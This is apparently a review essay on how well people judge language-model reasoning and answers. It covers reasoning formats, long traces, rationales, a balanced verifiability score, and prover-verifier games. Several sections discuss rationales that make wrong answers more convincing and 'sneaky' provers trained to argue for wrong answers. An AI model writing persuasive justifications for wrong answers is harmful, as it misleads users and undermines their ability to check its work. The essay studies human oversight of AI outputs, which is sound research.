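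The evidence that people worked faster is weak. Individual times varied by about 40 seconds around the averages, and no difference in time between any two formats was statistically significant. The paper also reports the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, for locating the error and for time. Three different measures would almost never produce identical statistics, so at least two of these results are probably mistakes. The other two findings still have support, because all three interactive formats significantly improved verdicts and locating the error in separate comparisons with plain text.

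It is unclear which feature helped. Verdicts didn't differ significantly among the interactive formats, so shared features, such as the colours and the summary, may matter more than the graph.

### Six ways of writing the reasoning

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) varied the reasoning as well as its appearance. They used six prompting methods to make GPT-5 solve the same problems in different ways, and kept only the problems it solved correctly every time. They then planted errors in some of the solutions, which averaged 3.8 steps.

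The study had fifty participants. In the part about errors, each person judged a single problem in all six formats, in random order. About half of the solutions were faulty.

| Format | Errors noticed | Faulty step located | Correct solutions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
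| Several sampled chains | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Solution from a template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

The figures for locating the error include only cases where the participant named a step. The response "I cannot determine" counted as noticing an error if the solution was faulty and as a wrong rejection if the solution was correct.

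People located errors best in the plain chain of thought and rejected the fewest correct solutions in that format. Lim and colleagues emphasise that its rate of wrong rejections was far below that of the subproblems format, but the difference is between two people and five. If the formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The plain chain's advantage over the plan format in locating errors, 21 of 22 against 12 of 21, is much harder to attribute to chance. The plain chain was hardly better than the subproblems format at locating errors.

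For the questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so participants judging those formats had to find factual errors as well as errors in arithmetic and logic. This may partly explain the poor result for templates, and it makes the result for subproblems more impressive.

Seeing the same problem six times probably made errors easier to notice in every format. In the bathroom example, someone who had already read two solutions ending in 50 would suspect the one ending in 60 before reading its steps. Random ordering spreads this advantage across the formats but doesn't remove it.

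Participants only slightly preferred the more structured formats. Thirteen people chose the plan as the most helpful format overall, while the plain chain and the subproblems got 11 votes each. The paper describes subproblems as the format participants rated best for both detecting and locating errors, but the vote counts support this only for locating errors, where subproblems led by 13 votes to 10. The plain chain led by 16 to 9 for detecting errors.

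### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Plain text was the worst format in one study and arguably the best in the other, but the researchers compared different things. Zhou and colleagues showed the same steps in different formats. Lim and colleagues compared solutions that GPT-5 had written in response to different prompts, so the wording, detail and number of steps also varied. Their plan format added text to read, whereas Zhou and colleagues' graph arranged existing steps to show which ones depended on which.

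A plan may also make it harder to locate an error. If a plan for the bathroom problem includes "divide by 10 to convert inches to feet", the mistake appears there and again when the model carries out the division. A participant who names the division has understood the problem but may have named the wrong step.

People could also move back and forth through the steps in the highlighted text and the graph, with the problem always in view. The structured formats in the study by Lim and colleagues had no comparable tools, so their results don't show that an interactive plan would be worse than plain text.

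The mix of items could reverse a ranking without any change in how people respond. Using the rates that Lim and colleagues found, this is how often people would give the right verdict in two of their formats:

| Format | Half of the solutions faulty | Nine in ten faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 92% | 92% |
| Plan, then solution | 88% | 94% |

The plan format does better when nearly everything is faulty, because wrong rejections then matter very little. These differences come from only a handful of responses, so they illustrate the problem but don't establish which format is better.

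The two sets of results are compatible because laying out existing steps more clearly seems to help people find errors, while asking the model for more elaborate reasoning may not.

### Reasoning written for the user

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested changes to both the text of the model's reasoning and the interface. The model wrote self-contained steps, each with a goal, its premises and a partial result. Users could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it relied on. If they found a mistake, they could describe it, and the model would redo the solution from that point.

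Eighty people recruited online each judged four arithmetic solutions by Llama 3.3-70B, two of which were wrong. The model had made the errors itself. Of the participants, 37 saw the user-centred version and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| Measure | User-centred | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Correct verdicts | 62% | 68% |
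| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People found the user-centred format significantly easier to use and more useful, but they weren't significantly better at judging the solutions. The last row is more worrying, because most people with this format accepted both wrong solutions. Together with the overall accuracy, these counts imply that people with the user-centred format caught roughly 24 to 35 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with 36 to 56 percent for those who saw ordinary reasoning.

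Schröppel suspects that length cancelled out the benefits of the clearer structure. In a separate test, outputs in the user-centred format were about three times as long, partly because tags marked each part of a step. Self-contained steps also repeat information so that the reader doesn't have to look back. The wrong solutions in the two groups also came from different prompts, so one group may have had subtler mistakes to find.

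In both formats, people missed far more errors than in the two studies with planted errors. The participants or the instructions may explain some of the gap, but a model's own mistakes could well be harder to notice than planted ones.

### Errors that are hard to see

One reason may be that models often leave things out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of a model's moral judgment about a scene, which consisted of an image and a short text, along with the model's reasoning. They asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The *d′* values below are calculated from the published rates.

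| Planted error | People who reported an error | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Omitted premise or step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two steps, and an invented detail by comparing a step with the scene. An omission leaves no false statement to find. Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models that work with images and text, and found that omissions were also the most common error.

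The odds that people reported an error were also about 40 percent lower when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt" than when its wording was neutral. This effect may be smaller in arithmetic, where readers can recalculate a doubtful figure, than in moral questions, which often have no agreed answer.

### Much longer traces

The arithmetic solutions in these experiments are much shorter than the traces reasoning models produce. In *TRACE* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 124 sentences in one experiment and 197 in another. No controlled experiment seems to have measured how often ordinary users find the faulty step in traces of this length. The closest studies measure how well people understand such traces, or how they feel about them.

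In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate either DeepSeek-R1's raw traces or one of three alternatives. The raw traces scored 4.65 out of 5 for mental demand, compared with 2.87 for summaries of under 100 words. People also found the summaries much easier to follow. But a summary that short may leave out the faulty step, and participants didn't have to look for errors.

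In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) grouped the steps of DeepSeek-R1's traces into phases, which users could expand to read the original text. The 18 participants understood the reasoning better with these displays than with raw text, and found the task less demanding. But people who understand a model's strategy can still miss a mistake in how the model carried it out.

Long traces also have a more complicated structure than a list of steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to look for errors in a trace. Several lost track of which premises supported which conclusions when the model branched off or corrected itself. In another trace, the model introduced a baseball statistic with words like "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established. A reader who checks only whether the later steps follow from the statistic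 will miss the problem.

The same researchers built a tool that flags suspicious steps and draws lines from each error to the steps that depend on it. Sixteen people tried it, including on a 97-step trace, and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The researchers conclude that it works better than reading plain text, but they didn't test a group that read plain text or report how many errors people found.

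A false step in a long trace may not mean that the answer is wrong. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most errors in such traces do not contribute to the final answer, often because the model abandons the line of reasoning that contains them. Under the rule used by Yeadon and colleagues, the first false step could be in one of these abandoned passages. Experimenters using long traces therefore have to decide whether people should look for the first error or the one that led to the answer.

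Records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, give some idea of how long it takes to find a faulty step, though they contain actions and their results as well as reasoning. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators typically needed 30 to 40 minutes to find the step where a single task went wrong. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotating a record took about as long, and four further rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours.

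Agreement can also fall as the records get longer. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators agreed almost perfectly about the critical step on one set of tasks (a kappa of 0.91). Kappa was 0.67 on a set with longer records and more code, even after the researchers removed every record on which no two annotators agreed.

*SearchAuditor* (2026) judged unaided reading too slow because the failed runs it studied averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It used a language model to propose passages that might contain the error, and annotators then checked these passages and could reject or replace them.

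Automatic detection shortens the search for faulty steps but makes its own errors. The detector in the tool by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues found 80 percent of the faulty steps in a test set, but about 70 percent of the steps it flagged were sound. A person who read only the flagged steps would miss a fifth of the errors and spend most of their time on false alarms.

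## Judging a language model's answer by its rationale

Someone who asks a language model a question usually wants to know whether to believe the answer, not which step of the reasoning is faulty. If they can work out the answer themselves, they can compare it with the model's. Otherwise, they have to judge the model's answer by its rationale, which the same model usually wrote.

### How a rationale can raise acceptance but not accuracy

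Suppose a person judges a model's answers to problems they can't solve, and half the answers are right. Seeing only the answers, they accept 60 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so 60 percent of their verdicts are correct. The model then adds fluent reasons to every answer. If the reasons make right and wrong answers look better by the same amount, the person might now accept 74 percent of the right answers and 56 percent of the wrong ones. They accept more answers, but only 59 percent of their verdicts are correct. Sensitivity (*d′*) is still about 0.5, while response bias (*c*) has moved from 0 to about −0.4.

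A rationale improves *d′* only if it looks less convincing, on average, when the answer is wrong. A false claim or a contradiction in the rationale could make it look less convincing then, but only to readers who notice the flaw.

If 90 percent of the answers were right, the same change in acceptance would hide the problem by raising accuracy from 60 to 71 percent.

### Exam problems that people can't solve

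In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati chose problems that participants were unlikely to solve. They recruited high school graduates and gave them physics, chemistry and maths problems from an entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

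- The model's full reasoning trace.
- A summary of the trace.
- An argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards.
- Arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

The *d′* and *c* values in the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Rationale | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct verdicts | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
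| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Another table in the paper gives different figures for some conditions, but the differences are too small to matter. For example, it gives 60.9 percent instead of 60.4 for right answers accepted without a rationale, and 76.0 instead of 75.0 with traces.

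Without a rationale, people did little better than guessing when judging whether a model's answer was right. Reasoning traces made them accept more right answers but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. One-sided arguments made them accept more answers, both right and wrong.

People's sense that they understood the model strongly affected which answers they accepted. When they found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time, and 55.8 percent of their verdicts were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6 percent of the time, and 66.7 percent of their verdicts were correct. They also rated the one-sided arguments helpful more often than the traces, 83.0 percent of the time compared with 56.5 percent, although a different model had written those arguments after the fact.

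### Do only two-sided arguments help?

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy and *d′* were practically the same with reasoning traces as with those arguments. The researchers also describe the arguments for and against as the only format that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did without a rationale, but the same table shows that the summaries did both too.

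The significance tests don't support the claim either, because they compare each of the other conditions only with two-sided arguments. Accuracy was significantly lower without a rationale (p = 0.032), but not significantly different with traces (p = 0.933). Palod and colleagues report no test of traces against no rationale. The raw improvement was 7.4 percentage points for traces and 7.3 for two-sided arguments, so the evidence for each is about equally good.

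That evidence is weak in both cases. The paper's interval for the raw benefit of two-sided arguments runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points, which includes zero. The percentages imply 116 correct verdicts out of 192 with two-sided arguments and 102 out of 192 without a rationale. A simple comparison of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.15. The significant result comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. It is also one of 15 such tests, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

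The better-supported finding is that people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw only an argument for it than when they saw arguments on both sides. The odds were 1.7 times as high (p = 0.017). Acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments did not differ significantly from acceptance with traces or with no rationale.

If the estimates are right, two-sided arguments and traces differ mainly in bias. Traces made people more willing to accept answers in general, while *c* was the same with two-sided arguments as with no rationale. Two-sided arguments would therefore suit someone for whom believing a wrong answer is worse than doubting a right one.

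A model can argue against any answer by listing mistakes that someone could have made, even if the solution contains none of them. For example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer listed possible mistakes, such as calculating one part as −1 instead of 1, but none that appeared in the solution.

Rationales seemed to help only participants who couldn't solve the problem. Their verdicts were correct 46.7 percent of the time without a rationale, 56.7 percent with two-sided arguments, and 58.9 percent with traces. Participants who reported knowing the answer immediately were correct 80.0 percent of the time without a rationale and 61.5 percent with two-sided arguments. The study was too small for these comparisons to be reliable, but a list of objections could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct judgment.

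### Sources and visible contradictions

Participants in that study had nothing to check the answers against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links to sources would help. In this study, 308 participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after seeing a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Each response was right or wrong, included an explanation or not, and included three links or not. Every participant saw one response for each of the eight combinations.

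The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

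| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Correct final answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative *d′* values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions for which the wrong answers were the ones most people already found plausible.

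Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong, while sources mostly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 percent, undoing much of the protection the sources had provided.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recorded no clicks on links from 189 of the 308 participants. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who saw links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful to begin with, and even they usually ended up with the wrong answer. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant pages could make an answer seem more credible without helping people catch a mistake.

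Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of these, from Theta, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A consistency check is enough to reject this answer, because 213 million is about half of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent.

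People clearly notice some contradictions, but the effect was modest. Participants agreed with about 73 percent of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a self-contradictory explanation hardly lowered agreement compared with no explanation. There were only three contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so participants could have rejected every self-contradictory response without rejecting any right answers.

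Extra detail in a rationale can also discourage people from looking elsewhere. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. One group saw how uncertain the model was about its whole response, a second saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

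People who saw a confidence score for each step did fewer web searches and checked fewer links. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model's answers more often. No version reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept confidence scores that were too high for wrong answers, because current methods often produce them. Someone who checks only the steps marked as uncertain will miss mistakes in steps with high scores.

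### The balanced verifiability score

A designer who wants better rationales needs a way to measure how much they help with a correctness check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues propose a *balanced verifiability score*. A rater first judges each answer without its rationale. The same rater, or another one, then judges it with the rationale. The first verdict sorts the answers into four cells, named as in a medical test:

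| | First verdict correct | First verdict incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Answer wrong | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |

For each cell, *v* is the share of verdicts that are correct when the rater sees the rationale. The score is the average of the four:

> *v*bal = ¼ (*v*TP + *v*FN + *v*TN + *v*FP)

A rater who accepts everything gets 1 in the two cells for right answers and 0 in the two for wrong answers, so the score is 0.5, however accurate the model is. A rater who rejects everything also scores 0.5. A rater who ignores the rationale and repeats the first verdict gets 1 in the TP and TN cells and 0 in the others, which also gives 0.5.

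But a high score doesn't prove that the rationale helped. Suppose a rater ignores the rationale, solves every problem from scratch, and is right 80 percent of the time regardless of the first verdict. All four cells and the score then equal 0.8. The measure is therefore better for comparing rationales for the same answers, judged by the same raters, than for deciding whether a rationale is good in absolute terms.

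### Students and language models as raters

Filling all four cells takes many judgments, so Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters. To test whether the models were reasonable substitutes for people, they had 19 university students judge 40 answers to competition maths problems. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's justification, and had up to four minutes per answer, without a calculator or scratch paper.

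The students gave correct verdicts 83.6 percent of the time without the justifications and 80.9 percent with them. With only about 145 judgments of each kind, the results are compatible with any effect from a gain of around 6 percentage points to a loss of around 12. The students had to pass a test of judging worked solutions to take part, and they could evidently check most of the answers by themselves. The study therefore tested people who had little need for a rationale, unlike most of the participants in the study of Indian exam problems.

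Three small models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated the same 40 answers. The next table gives the models' average accuracy and their agreement with the students (Cohen's kappa).

| What the models saw and did | Models correct | Students correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.07 |
| Answer only, reasoning first | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.48 |
| Answer and justification, immediate verdict | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.50 |
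| Answer and justification, reasoning first | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.49 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement between the students and the models as high, but a kappa of about 0.5 is moderate, and most of it arises because both groups usually judged the answers correctly. Half of the 40 answers were correct. If the students and the models had made their mistakes independently, and had been equally accurate on right and wrong answers, kappa would have been about 0.47 without justifications and 0.43 with them, only slightly below the observed values.

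The models can therefore stand in for students when a researcher needs similar overall accuracy. But they provide little information about which rationales would mislead a person, which is what someone designing a rationale most needs to know.

In the main experiments, the researchers let the models reason before judging an answer shown alone, but required an immediate verdict when the justification was included. These settings matched the students' behaviour most closely, but they change two things between the first verdict and the second. If a model correctly rejects an answer shown alone and then accepts it with the justification, the cause could be a persuasive justification or the lack of reasoning beforehand.

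### Do more accurate models write less checkable rationales?

Zhu and colleagues scored seven models on five benchmarks and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. Two of the models illustrate the pattern on school arithmetic problems:

| | Tulu 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that were right | 88.2% | 95.9% |
| *v*TP | 0.98 | 0.99 |
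| *v*FN | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| *v*TN | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| *v*FP | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Balanced score | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The difference is almost entirely in the wrong answers. The raters accepted 74 percent of the wrong DeepSeek-V3 answers they had previously rejected, correctly, once they saw its justifications.

A result like this could mean that stronger models write more deceptive rationales, but there are other explanations. DeepSeek-V3 got only about 4 percent of 200 questions wrong, so two of its four cells rest on very few errors. A strong model's remaining errors are also likely to be on the hardest or most ambiguous questions, and some could be mistakes in the answer key. Any rationale for such an answer would be hard to fault. A fairer test would have models of different strengths justify the same wrong answers.

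The trend has exceptions. On the competition maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3 percent of the time and had the highest score of the seven models, 0.83.

The paper also concludes that *post-training*, the stages that turn a model trained to predict text into an assistant, greatly improves accuracy but not verifiability. The detailed results contradict the claim about verifiability. For two model families on four benchmarks, the finished model's verifiability score was higher than the initial model's in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13.

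On school arithmetic, both model families scored highest after training on example responses. Their scores fell at the next stage, which trained them on which of two responses people prefer. For Tulu 3.1, *v*FP fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this preference training makes all justifications more fluent and removes clues that an answer is wrong. On the other three benchmarks, though, scores rose at the same stage.

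### Rewriting a rationale to expose mistakes

Another model could rewrite rationales that make wrong answers too convincing. Zhu and colleagues tried this without changing any answers. Dividing the text into numbered steps, making it more formal or shortening it had inconsistent effects, and all three lowered the scores on school arithmetic. Making a model's least confident responses sound less certain did little, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were wrong.

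Two methods did better, and both of them added information:

- *Reflect-and-rephrase* compares the response with several alternative responses to the same question. It then rewrites the justification to point out possible errors and uncertain steps. It raised the scores of all three models tested on both sets of maths problems, by 0.02 to 0.08.
- *Oracle-rephrase* extracts the claims from a justification and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. It inserts a visible note beside any claim that isn't labelled correct. It raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

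Comparing responses didn't work reliably for factual questions, and it lowered one model's score by 0.07. A likely reason is that alternative solutions to a maths problem can reveal a calculation error, while several responses to a factual question can repeat the same false claim.

The oracle method deserves little credit for making the original reasoning easier to check, because it gives the reader a second opinion from a stronger model, and a reader with access to that model could ask it the question directly. The notes also helped less than one might expect, perhaps because a wrong answer can depend on a claim that the stronger model failed to flag.

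All of these results come from model raters. Some methods could work differently with people, especially those that only change the presentation. The model raters read plain text, so they couldn't benefit from features like the interactive layouts that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### Training models to write checkable rationales

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can judge. The main method is a *prover-verifier game*, in which the model (the prover) writes solutions and the checker (the verifier) estimates the probability that each one is correct. Early work in 2021 covered yes-or-no problems. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) extended the game to school maths, where the prover also has to find the answer.

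Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give a formal definition of what the game is supposed to achieve. Let π(*x*) be the prover's solution to problem *x*, and *v*(*x*, *z*) the verifier's estimate that solution *z* is correct. The prover is *checkable* if some verifier has two properties:

- Completeness: whenever π(*x*) has the right answer, *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
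- Soundness: whenever any solution *z′* has a wrong answer, *v*(*x*, *z′*) = 0.

Completeness rules out a verifier that rejects everything. Soundness is very hard to achieve because it covers every possible argument for a wrong answer, including ones written to deceive. Training therefore includes a "sneaky" prover that is rewarded for making wrong answers convincing. The verifier learns to reject this prover's arguments, the prover learns to produce new ones, and the process repeats.

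The definition concerns only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. If the prover answers "Canberra" because a country's capital is its largest city, completeness requires the verifier to accept the solution because the answer is correct, even though it is inconsistent with the rationale. The game trains a verifier to check whether answers are correct, and any improvement in the reasoning is a by-product.

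According to Kim and Lee, Kirchner and colleagues' prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, solved 60 percent of the maths problems, while a model trained only to get the right answer solved 80 percent. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

Kim and Lee's solution is to divide the work between two models. They train the solver only to find the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator writes justifications for wrong answers, and receives the true answer so that it can avoid giving it.

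They prove that the game is in equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy, exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound. Real training may not reach that point, but two rounds with small, older models gave these results on school maths:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
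| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it almost completely avoided the tax. The ordinary game's poor result may exaggerate the tax, because the single prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the loss.

Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" when its answer matches the solver's. This isn't faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translator is a separate model that writes after the solver has finished, and its text may describe reasoning the solver never used. This would be acceptable on Fok and Weld's view if people could check the proof.

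When the solver is wrong, the translator has to argue for the wrong answer, and readers can protect themselves only by recognising that the argument fails. In training, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters does this checking, and people may not notice the same flaws or be misled by the same arguments. Zhu and colleagues describe this kind of training as producing reasoning that people can also check, but Kim and Lee didn't test their version with people. They observed that the translator's text generally became shorter and more structured. Zhu and colleagues tried to add those same qualities by rewriting, but this didn't make wrong answers reliably easier for their model raters to catch.
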